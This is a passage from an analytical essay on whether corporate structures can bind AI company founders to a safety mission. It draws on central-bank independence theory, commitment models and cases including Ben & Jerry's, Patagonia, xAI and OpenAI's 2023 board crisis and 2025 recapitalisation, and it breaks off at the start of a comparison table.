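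Rotondi objected that Jensen had left out the central banker's reputation. If the banker also wants people to trust her, delegation can be credible when dismissing her is costly but not prohibitively so. The paper *Delegation of Monetary Policy* finds that suitable incentive schemes can achieve zero inflation in economies where impatience would otherwise prevent it. These results depend on who moves first and what the public can see, so they cannot show whether a particular company's trustees are secure.

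The founder can transfer her votes permanently, so the premise that she keeps the power to overrule the guardian is the easiest one for a company to avoid. The objection then applies to whoever can still remove the guardian, perhaps a large majority of investors. These investors may be tempted by the same profits, but the founder can no longer overrule the guardian alone.

McCallum still saw a case for independent central banks. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010), he argued that looser policy raises output within two or three months but inflation only after a year or two, so impatient officials will tend to inflate. A central bank insulated from daily politics can take the longer view. The same reasoning favours giving a present-biased founder's decision to someone more patient, though that person must still be hard to overrule.

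### Evidence from central banks

Inflation has tended to be lower in countries with more independent central banks. In the best-known comparison, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers studied 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and the lowest inflation. Independence did not seem to make growth slower or less steady, although Rogoff's model predicts larger swings in employment under a conservative banker.

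A country whose people hate inflation may choose both an independent central bank and low inflation, without either causing the other. Germans, for example, remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s. This possibility weakens some economists' conclusion that independence lowers inflation without drawbacks.

Adam Posen argued in 1995 that a central bank stays independent only where a powerful group wants low inflation and defends the bank, and that this group is usually the financial industry. He also found no evidence that independence makes a promise to reduce inflation more believable. According to Rotondi, Posen offered no formal model and Alesina disputed his findings.

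*The fallacies of central bank independence* (Forder, 2022) describes the spread of independence as an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution", which the Bank of England Act of 1998 practically completed. Many governments changed their central banks at about the same time, while inflation was also falling for other reasons, so it is difficult to tell how much of the fall was due to independence.

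Legal independence doesn't stop politicians from trying to influence a central bank. Carola Binder found in 2018 that about 10% of central banks face political pressure on average, and that this pressure is associated with higher inflation. That fits the relocation objection, although politicians may also press harder when the economy is already in trouble.

The evidence makes it plausible that guardians help, but it is weaker on whether they can help without allies. If Posen was right, an AI company's trustees need the support of an influential group that loses when the company abandons its mission. Employees and investors who hold shares may be the company's most influential groups, and they often gain from a faster launch.

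### Guardians who do too much

Companies offer far fewer cases. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) found only three companies where people not appointed by investors can sacrifice profit for a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also answer to foundations or trusts, but they have no outside investors who could lose money because of the mission.

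Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little, because the company needs money and the guardians aren't rewarded for resisting that pressure. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but add that guardians may also do too much, harming investors and setting back their own mission. Investors can't dismiss guardians for bad judgment, and no payment scheme rewards good judgment.

Real guardians differ from the central banker in Rogoff's model, who has known, stable priorities and full control over policy. They may change their minds about what the mission requires or choose successors with other concerns. They may also start a dispute that they lack the power to win, as happened at Ben & Jerry's.

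### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. They sold stock to the public in 1984 but kept control through a special class of shares. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the conglomerate Unilever bought the company.

Unilever agreed to share power to get the deal. It appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while an 11-member board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The board could also block any use of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with that integrity. Nine members were independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of those nine could have one of them removed.

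For two decades, Unilever and the board kept their disputes private. The directors sometimes considered suing but did not. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan in 2008 to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected.

They finally fell out over Israel. Since the late 1980s a local licensee, Avi Zinger, had made the ice cream and sold it in Israel and in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a non-profit concerned with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, became chair in 2018.

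On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a statement that the brand would stay in Israel through a different arrangement, which the board publicly disowned. Israeli law prohibits sellers from discriminating by location, so the company could hardly have stopped selling in the territories without leaving Israel altogether.

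At least half a dozen American states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. The directors had wanted to end those sales, but they could no longer do so by withholding a licence.

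The directors sued Unilever on 5 July 2022. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The directors sued again in November 2024, claiming that Unilever had broken the settlement, which it denied.

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

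The 2000 agreement mainly bound Unilever, so it is little evidence of whether founders will bind themselves, but it does illustrate the relocation objection. Unilever could not dismiss the guardians, but it sold the business they were trying to restrict, and its successor changed the rules on who could serve. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the new rules is still disputed, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as if the directors were secure.

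### How much the cases can prove

The damage to investors is hard to measure. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same month, and investors were worried about rising commodity prices, so the boycott may explain only a small part of the fall.

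Zinger was already selling the ice cream in the territories before the directors acted, so it is also an exaggeration to say that they achieved the opposite of their aim. They did lose the chance to stop him later, but they won money for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

Fried and Reiter argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which centred on matters such as sustainable farming and charity and was supposed to be "nonpartisan". That is a reasonable reading, but the mission statement they quote also includes a promise to "eliminate injustices" in "international communities", which the directors could reasonably cite. Neither reading is clearly wrong, and any broadly worded mission carries the risk of this kind of ambiguity.

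It is also unclear from these cases whether guardians have too much power or too little. The Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from handing over the business in Israel. In the other failure that Fried and Reiter describe, OpenAI's board could dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023 but could not keep its staff. Both sets of guardians could start a conflict but lacked the power to win it. Giving them less power might have prevented the conflict, while giving them more might have let them win at the investors' expense.

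Three companies are too few to show how often such arrangements fail. One has not had a public crisis, and another lasted two decades before it did. The small number does not weaken the more modest claim that guardians can harm their own cause. Fried told Gioino that a structure has to work for the long term, including under successors who are "not as congenial" as the people who first run it. That is good advice even if Ben & Jerry's turns out to be unusual. Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

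Fried and Reiter acknowledge that harm to investors is not in itself a failure, since a mission may be worth the sacrifice. They say they do not know whether fully protected guardians at OpenAI are good for society. They doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would achieve much, because unguarded rivals would take up the projects that guarded companies gave up. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. If rivals would instead follow a cautious company's example, guardians could do more good than Fried and Reiter expect.

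### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and the Danish foundations

Some large companies have prospered for decades under guardians. A charitable trust holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker, and uses its income to support a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both companies also have public stockholders.

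Fried and Reiter argue that the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach it by choosing directors who gave up profit for other goals. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the company's profits to meet its aims, which are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and to fund research and humanitarian causes. In both cases the mission depends on commercial success, whereas an AI company's mission may require it to give up a profitable product.

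Trustees and stockholders can still disagree. Fried and Reiter cite a study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that the trust's control of Hershey had costs of its own. But these disagreements are usually milder than a disagreement over whether the company should sell its best product.

Many other Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, belong to foundations. Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that foundation-owned companies in Denmark survived longer than others, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. Thomsen and Caspar Rose had earlier compared listed companies and found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than the rest.

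These results count against the idea that a company must decline if its owners have no personal stake in its profits. They don't prove that foundations make companies last longer, since founders tend to leave already strong businesses to foundations. They also provide little evidence about whether a foundation would restrain its company. A foundation that relies on dividends has good reason to protect the company from takeovers and short-sighted managers, but the Danish foundations have seldom had to stop a company from selling a profitable product that might harm the public.

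## What a structure must contain to bind its founders

A structure that binds a founder must let her respond to an emergency without letting her call anything an emergency. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out the best compromise between these two aims for someone who expects both temptation and useful new information.

### How tight the binding should be

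The person in the model divides money between spending now and saving. Before deciding, she learns how urgently she needs to spend, which nobody else can observe. If outsiders could verify her need, she could sign a contract in advance that fixed the right amount for every case. Since they can't, any freedom to use her private knowledge also lets her give in to temptation.

Under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a minimum. She must save at least a set amount and may choose freely above it.

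The same reasoning can set a minimum test period for an AI model. Suppose a founder has twelve months before rivals make her next model obsolete. She divides them between t months of testing and s months of sales. Only she can observe the urgency of a launch, θ, which is equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1.5. In advance, she wants to make this sum as large as possible:

θ ln(s) + ln(t)

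When the time comes, present bias reduces the weight she gives to testing, and she maximises this instead:

θ ln(s) + 0.8 ln(t)

With these numbers, the best minimum is about 5.3 months.

| Urgency of a launch | Testing she wants in advance | Testing she chooses if free | Testing under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (θ = 0.5) | 8.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Average (θ = 1) | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |
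| High (θ = 1.5) | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 5.3 months |

Judged by her original preferences, the minimum loses about 40% less than complete freedom does, and about two-thirds less than a fixed six-month period. It still leaves her tests slightly too short in calm periods, and in the most urgent case it makes her test for half a month longer than she would have wanted in advance.

Planning in advance, the founder would want at least 4.8 months of testing even in the worst emergency. If she later asks for less, she must be giving in to temptation, so refusing her does no harm. A request for five months is harder to judge, because a founder without present bias might also make it in a severe emergency. The best minimum is still high enough to rule out five months, because on average the extra restraint is worth more than the lost flexibility.

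The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger. If the founder gave testing a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best minimum would rise to about 5.8 months.

A simple minimum is the best rule only if the likelihood of greater urgency doesn't fall too abruptly at some point. Otherwise, the founder may do better by also ruling out some choices in the middle of the range. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", in which a person who makes certain choices must also waste some of her resources.

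Amador and colleagues point out that their reasoning also supports spending caps for governments that value public spending more than citizens do. A company could similarly cap the computing power it uses to train models. Such limits are easy to check, but they measure only quantity, so a founder could meet a requirement on testing time with 5.3 months of superficial tests.

### Escape clauses

Many real rules combine a limit with a way to exceed it. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, study a person who may choose freely up to a limit and may exceed it if she requests an audit that confirms her need. They find this arrangement is best when audits are cheap enough. Auditing every case is never best, however cheap audits are. When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only moderately urgent cases, but the auditor must then stick to decisions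 that look wasteful after the audit.

Pension plans and trade agreements often work this way. Savers can withdraw pension money early if they document special circumstances. In *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017), governments set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but must prove that circumstances justify going above it.

How well a rule binds depends heavily on the wording of its escape clause. According to Halac and Yared, Germany's fiscal rule allowed extra borrowing until 2010 whenever there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe almost any recession. The later version's escape clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must also approve the borrowing and a plan to repay it, but this is a limited check because a German government usually has a majority in parliament.

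Audits don't help if nobody can verify an emergency in time. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) summarises an alternative she modelled in 1992. A government appoints a conservative central banker and keeps the power to override or dismiss her, but incurs a penalty if it does. After a small shock, overriding her isn't worth the penalty, so she sets the policy she prefers. After a large one, she gives way just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting her policy and overriding it. The government therefore gets some flexibility when it needs it most, without ever incurring the penalty.

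The same device improves on the absolute guardian from the earlier corner-cutting model, who gave no weight to commercial gain. Suppose overriding this guardian reduces the founder's payoff by 2. After a shock of 1, she would gain only 1.5 from overriding, before subtracting that 2, so the guardian can refuse to cut any corners. After a shock of 3, she would gain more than 4, so the guardian allows some corner-cutting (p = 0.61).

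| Who decides | Founder's average loss, shocks of size 1 | Founder's average loss, shocks of size 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The founder | 3.33 | 6.00 |
| An absolute guardian whom nobody can override | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| An absolute guardian whom the founder can override at a cost of 2 | 2.50 | 5.81 |

In Lohmann's account, an audience deters overrides when it can notice and punish them. Voters can remove a government, but they rarely know enough to tell a justified exception from an abuse. Bankers and economists can tell the difference but are too few to decide an election, so she thinks a good institution needs several audiences. An AI company's customers might notice that it had dismissed a trustee, while safety researchers could judge whether it had a good reason to shorten a test.

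She also recommends including a *Sollbruchstelle*, a German engineering term for a part designed to break first so that the rest of the machine survives. A company might let one launch rule lapse in a crisis so that nobody needs to abolish its trust.

Her theory can be used to excuse too much, though. She suggests that the International Monetary Fund's poor record of making borrowers keep their promises may partly reflect flexibility, but a list of broken promises looks much the same whether an informed audience forgave them or nobody ever took them seriously.

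### Who decides that circumstances have changed

A release clause may take effect because circumstances have changed or because the person tempted to break the commitment wants it to. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) similarly distinguishes clauses triggered by a rule from clauses that a policymaker can use at will by accepting a penalty.

Clauses of the second kind can fail because the temptation to use them depends on what people expect. Suppose the founder in the earlier example has no guardian but has promised never to cut corners, and she loses 2 if she breaks the promise. If others expect her to keep it, she would gain only 1.5 by breaking it after a shock of 1, which is less than she would lose, so she keeps it. If they expect her to break it after such a shock, they treat the company with more suspicion from the start. Keeping the promise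 then hurts her more, and she gains 2.16 by breaking it, which is more than she loses, so she breaks it and this expectation comes true as well.

In the bad case her average loss is 3.80, including the penalty for breaking the promise, compared with 2.50 if she had no way out. Obstfeld likewise found that a country with such an escape clause can end up far worse off than one with a permanently fixed exchange rate. He adds that the penalty should fall on the policymaker personally, because one that also hurts the public doesn't produce the best policy. For a company, that would favour a penalty that takes some of the founder's own shares rather than one that shuts down a service hospitals use.

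Founders can release themselves from a promise if they decide when its exceptions apply. If they control the board, a clause that lets the company shorten its tests whenever "the board considers it necessary" depends on their wishes. The same problem can arise when a clause mentions an outside event. For example, a promise to pause might lapse once "a rival is close behind", with the founders deciding what counts as close. A clause that lets the company shorten its tests when a public agency declares a cyber emergency depends instead on a change in the world.

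### Seven features and how to check them

Theory therefore suggests looking for seven things in a mission-bound structure. An outsider could test for each of them, at least with access to the company's documents. Each also resembles something that provides much less protection.

| Feature | Observable test | What people may mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The founders adopt it before the temptation is strong | They sign before the company has a valuable product or large investors | An early announcement of powers that begin years later |
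| 2. It limits the founders as well as investors | The founders can no longer make some decision that they could once have made together | Extra votes that protect founders from investors |
| 3. It covers the acts they fear | Someone else can stop a training run, a launch or a faster schedule | A profit cap, or a veto over selling the company |
| 4. Founders neither choose nor remove the guardians | Founders have no say in guardians' appointment, pay or removal | Directors who have no business ties to the company but whom founders elect |
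| 5. Guardians have the information, time and power to act | They see test results before a launch and can delay it | An advisory board, or a right to receive notice |
| 6. Founders do not control release | Their votes cannot change the rules, and someone else decides whether an exception applies | A two-thirds vote that founders and their friends can deliver |
| 7. It survives threats to leave | The company could keep operating without its largest funder, its main supplier or a key team | Strong legal powers that nobody has yet challenged |

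#### Timing and scope

Founders should bind themselves early because a founder whose values have already changed no longer wants to. Even a founder whose values are intact may write a self-serving rule if she already knows which decision is coming. Obstfeld notes that a government's knowledge of current conditions would "contaminate its choice of rule", and that this effect is stronger the less the government cares about the future. A founder who writes a launch policy a week before a launch has the same problem.

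However, founders who act very early know little about what they will need, as OpenAI's founders discovered after they chose a charity. Founders can reduce this problem by appointing guardians early and leaving the detailed rules to them.

A structure limits its founders only if it would hinder them even when they all agreed on something reckless and no investor objected. A clause that lets directors put safety ahead of profit fails this test, because it permits caution without requiring it.

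A structure can also bind founders firmly but restrict the wrong decisions. An AI company's founders might fear that they will later train a dangerous model, release it too soon or race rivals. The power to block a merger gives a trust no direct control over any of these acts. The power to choose directors affects all three, but slowly, because new directors have to take their seats and then persuade or replace the executives.

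Racing is especially hard to cover with a rule because it usually results from many decisions about budgets, hiring and launch dates, each of which may look reasonable on its own. A cap on computing power or a minimum interval between launches would be easier to enforce than a general ban on racing, but either could stop the company from doing something useful.

Profit caps target a motive without restricting the acts it might lead to. Weiss adds that they may target the wrong motive. Many of the largest investors in AI start-ups are technology companies that want early access to new products or new markets for their own products. An investor that also sells computing power to the start-up could profit from faster development no matter how low the cap on its shares is.

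#### Guardians who can say no

If founders can replace a guardian, they can reverse her decision by appointing someone who will decide differently, which is the relocation objection again. Independence is hard to achieve because the founders usually choose the first guardians. A better test of independence is who chooses the second group, and whether anyone can offer its members a well-paid job afterwards.

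If guardians choose their own successors, the founders have no say in the choice, but the guardians become what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", who answer only to themselves. A university, a court or a group of charities could appoint the guardians instead. These bodies would have their own interests, but none would profit from an early launch as a founder would.

Independent people also tend to know less than founders, as Weiss warns, so a structure that only removes conflicts of interest might replace deliberate corner-cutting with honest mistakes. Guardians need their own technical staff and the right to question the company's researchers without going through the chief executive.

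They also need enough time, which they would have if the company needed their approval before each launch.

Guardians should have some mild powers. A guardian whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive must either tolerate a minor lapse or cause a crisis. In Lohmann's model, the central banker can give way a little because she sets policy directly. A guardian who could order two more weeks of testing could compromise in a similar way.

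#### Release and outside pressure

Founders who control the release clause can cancel their own promise. Whether they control it depends on who holds the votes as well as the percentage the charter requires. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes and the founders have half, they need only another sixth of the total, which early employees may supply.

A structure that founders can override by accepting a penalty binds them only if the penalty is large enough to deter them when the stakes are highest. A $10 million penalty would do little to deter a founder whose shares may gain billions.

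Legal control can also fail when staff or suppliers the company can't replace threaten to leave, as described in the amoral-drift argument. Weiss adds that investors often pay in stages, so they can make demands before each payment.

Founders may have this kind of influence too. If customers and staff are loyal to a founder personally, she can threaten to leave, and the guardians may give in even though she has no vote. So a structure that formally binds its founders may not constrain them in practice until the company can manage without them.

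The best evidence that a structure can survive such threats is that its guardians have already prevailed against one. Few companies will have such a record. For the rest, outsiders can look for cash reserves, several suppliers of computing power and long contracts. Cash reserves are less reassuring if the company's main supplier provided them.

### Necessary features and matters of degree

Three of the seven features are necessary for a structure to bind its founders to the mission in the way the self-binding explanation requires. The structure must limit the founders, cover the acts they fear, and make it hard for them to release themselves.

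Guardians must be independent, but not every structure needs them. A founder who irrevocably gives her shares to a charity can no longer sell them for her own gain, so no one needs to watch her afterwards. But founders can't give away a future launch decision in the same way, so an AI company will nearly always need someone to judge such decisions as they arise.

Timing, the guardians' capacity to act and resistance to outside pressure are matters of degree. A founder can bind herself late if she has the willpower, and guardians who have six weeks to study a model are better able to act than those who have one week. There is still a minimum, since guardians who learn of a launch from news reports have no useful power.

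For this reason, counting the features would be misleading. A structure with six of the seven may bind nobody if it lacks control over release, while one that is modestly strong in all seven may work fairly well.

Founders who fully trust themselves might still adopt a structure with all seven to reassure researchers or regulators. Others who do fear they will give in may choose a weak structure because they underestimate the temptation, as some of the savers in the Philippines seem to have done. Readers can therefore use the list to judge whether a structure binds, but they need other evidence, such as the offers the founders turned down, to judge why the founders chose it.

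### Five cases

When Google listed in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept shares with ten votes each, while new investors got one vote per share. They adopted this arrangement before the public owned any stock, and it gave them some protection from investors who wanted quick profits. But it didn't limit Page and Brin. If they had wanted to abandon the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil", their extra votes would have made it easier. The arrangement entrenched the founders' control, so it could serve the public only as long as their own judgment did.

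Google bought DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. After the sale, the decision was Google's, and it had little reason to give up control it had paid for. DeepMind's founders could have made independence a condition of the sale, at the risk of a lower price or no deal.

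It is less clear that the plan would have been self-binding. Greater independence would mainly have restricted Google and might have given DeepMind's leaders more freedom. To bind them, the plan would also have needed guardians who could stop DeepMind's own research.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, became a Nevada benefit corporation within weeks of its registration in 2023, well before it had a product to protect. Nevada's version of this legal form had an advantage over Delaware's because, according to the Future of Life Institute, Nevada's attorney general can sue a company that drifts from its stated purpose, and Delaware law provides no equivalent.

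xAI's registered purpose as a benefit corporation was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". A company could race as fast as possible and still claim to serve that aim, so the purpose did not restrict the acts that people worried about AI usually fear. The status was also easy to give up, and xAI dropped it in May 2024, about 13 months after adopting it. After that, the attorney general could no longer enforce the purpose.

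Hardly anyone noticed that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation. A comparison of AI companies that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 still listed it as one. In Lohmann's terms, the commitment had no attentive audience, so the company could abandon it without political consequences.

**Patagonia's purpose trust.** In September 2022, Yvon Chouinard's family gave away Patagonia, the outdoor-clothing company he had founded nearly fifty years earlier. Patagonia's *Kicking off its next 50 years, the company is “going purpose” instead* (2022) announced that a new Patagonia Purpose Trust owned all the voting stock, 2% of the total. The other 98% went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit that receives the profits Patagonia doesn't reinvest and spends them on environmental causes.

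Fortune (2022) concluded that the Chouinards had given away the profits but retained strong control, because the family would elect and oversee the trust's leaders and keep seats on the company's board.

Fortune is right about control, but the profits matter too. A family that can no longer sell the company for its own gain has much less reason to weaken the mission for money. Fast Company Middle East reports that the stock can never be sold and that the trust has no individual beneficiaries, so the Chouinards have bound themselves firmly against cashing out.

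They have bound themselves less firmly against changing their minds about what the mission requires, because they choose the guardians. The trust can dismiss the chief executive if the board fails to, but the family oversees the trust. The strongest check is an independent "Protector" who can enforce the trust's purpose. How much this adds depends on who can replace the Protector and whether the Protector would challenge the family over an honest disagreement about the environment.

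Patagonia is also an easier case than an AI company. It has no outside investors, so its guardians do not have to worry that a funder will withhold the next billion dollars. A family that already owns a profitable clothing business can refuse outside investment, but an AI developer that did so might not be able to train its next model.

Under an informal proposal made online, an AI company would issue restricted shares, perhaps 90% of the company, to a trusted critic of racing. The shares would be worthless to the critic unless the company entered the race. If it did, they would become ordinary stock, leaving the founders with very little of the company.

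This penalty looks severe. Suppose the company is worth $100 billion if it stays cautious and $150 billion if it races. Racing would cut the value of the existing owners' holdings from $100 billion to $15 billion.

But the critic would gain $135 billion, so even someone chosen for her opposition to racing would have a strong reason to decide that this particular race was justified. She could also make a deal with the owners before the company acts. If they paid her $30 billion to give up the shares, they could race and keep $120 billion. Both sides would be richer than if the company had stayed cautious, and the penalty would never apply.

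The proposal fails because the founders can buy their release from a guardian who profits when the mission fails, even though its terms limit the founders and cover one of the acts they fear. Giving the shares to thousands of people would make such a deal harder to negotiate, but each shareholder would still benefit from a race. Destroying part of the company's value instead would leave nobody to bribe, but creditors would object, and a government might step in to save an important business.

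The trigger is also hard to define, because it must be clear enough for a court to apply but must not transfer most of the company by mistake when a careful model scores well on a test.

A better version would give the critic votes but no money. If the company raced, the founders would lose control to the critic, who would have no financial reason to want it to race. This would resemble a trust with a trigger, and someone independent would still have to decide when the company had begun to race.

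## Does OpenAI's structure bind its leaders?

OpenAI's leaders tried once to end the nonprofit's control of the business, and the nonprofit's directors tried once to dismiss the chief executive. Both attempts failed, so the nonprofit's control is more than a formality but weaker than it appears in its legal documents.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

In 2019 the nonprofit's directors moved OpenAI's staff and work into a for-profit subsidiary, which allowed them to accept $1 billion from Microsoft. As Fried and Reiter describe it, the directors had full control of the subsidiary. They alone elected and removed one another, so investors could not replace them. Only a minority of them could have a financial interest in the business.

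The profit cap was a set multiple of each investment, but the Future of Life Institute notes that its size was not transparent. The size matters because a high cap restrains hardly anyone. With a cap of 100 times, for example, an investor who put in $1 billion could take out $100 billion before the nonprofit received any of the gain.

OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that the mission took precedence over profit. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, says the subsidiary's operating agreement also put the mission first.

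The directors could change much of this themselves, although charity regulators could object. During the 2019 reorganisation, the nonprofit removed from its mission statement the founding promise to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

On paper, this structure had most of the features that would bind a founder. OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity before they had a product, and the directors could dismiss the chief executive or stop any launch or training run.

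OpenAI's structure was weaker on the independence and knowledge of its guardians, the directors. By November 2023, three of the six were founders: Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and the researchers Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. These three needed a founder's vote to form a majority. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fried and Reiter cite. That left them no chance to use their legal power to delay it.

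### The dismissal of November 2023

At noon on 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board. News reports also described worries that he was bringing products to market too quickly, and a clash with Toner over a paper in which she had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, heard of the decision only minutes before the board announced it.

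No investor had the votes to reverse the dismissal, so Altman's supporters had to persuade or pressure the directors. Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

On 19 November the directors appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive and told staff that they stood by their decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the directors' first choice as interim chief executive, also signed it.

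The directors agreed on 22 November to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Only D'Angelo kept his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to resign believable. People who resign together normally risk their income, but these employees could have kept their colleagues, their work and their chief executive. The offer also weakened the directors' last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse, because much of its work would have continued inside Microsoft without a guardian who had a duty to OpenAI's mission.

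So the directors' legal power held, but the structure did not withstand the staff's threat to leave. The episode is weaker evidence about milder decisions, because the directors were removing a popular chief executive. It is hard to know whether staff would have rebelled over a one-month delay to a model.

### Whether the directors misjudged

In a May 2024 article in *The Economist*, which Fried and Reiter cite, Toner and McCauley argued that AI firms must not govern themselves. They noted that senior staff who focused on safety had left after Altman's return. OpenAI's directors had full legal control and an explicit duty to humanity, but they could not make Altman's dismissal last a week. Other companies' boards are unlikely to do better without outside help.

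Fried and Reiter read the same events as a failure by the directors meant to guard the mission. They call the result "double trouble" because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and also set back the mission. Altman stayed, most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors accountable to people with money at risk would have caused such a crisis.

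The evidence that the dismissal backfired is stronger than the evidence that it made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever and Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and they might have left later for other reasons. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened the two departures, and they acknowledge that the directors may have acted for reasons unrelated to safety.

The directors prepared badly. They gave their largest investor almost no notice, and their brief statement gave staff little reason to take their side. A board that had explained itself and secured a replacement the staff respected might have prevailed. But advance notice would have given Altman's allies more time to organise.

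The two readings are compatible. Poor judgment led the directors to start a fight they could not win because the staff could easily leave. Better directors might have avoided the crisis, but they would have faced the same threat of staff leaving, and OpenAI's leaders now knew that this threat worked.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control, OpenAI proposed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Fried and Reiter report that this was partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its leaders removed the cap but had to leave the nonprofit in control.

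The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares in the business, OpenAI Group. These shares give it the sole right to appoint Group's directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation's own directors still choose their successors.

Other stockholders can now dismiss up to a third of Group's directors in any twelve months, if holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation agree. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) objects that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. Fried and Reiter think it has little effect, because the Foundation can immediately appoint someone else. At first, investors may also have needed Microsoft's agreement to use it. When the deal closed, stockholders other than the Foundation held 74% of Group, including Microsoft's stake of about 27%. If votes followed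 shares, the rest could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft.

Profits no longer have a cap. All holders now own the same type of ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It had become the largest American charity by December 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

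Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed. This is plausible, since the warrant pays only if Group becomes worth roughly $5 trillion, assuming it issues no new shares. But the nonprofit's old stake also rewarded enormous success, because by Not For Private Gain's account it consisted of about 2% of the equity and all profits above the caps. The more important change is that investors can now keep gains that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps.

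The nonprofit also lost a special claim on AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI technologies "for the Nonprofit to govern" and excluded them from Microsoft's rights to its inventions, so the nonprofit could have declined to sell AGI if it judged that best for humanity. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the Foundation can influence how AGI is used only through its powers over safety and over Group's board.

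In return, Group's directors accepted a stricter duty than an ordinary public benefit corporation imposes. On safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Measured against the seven features, the three versions compare as follows:

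| Feature | 2019, on paper | November 2023, under strain | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
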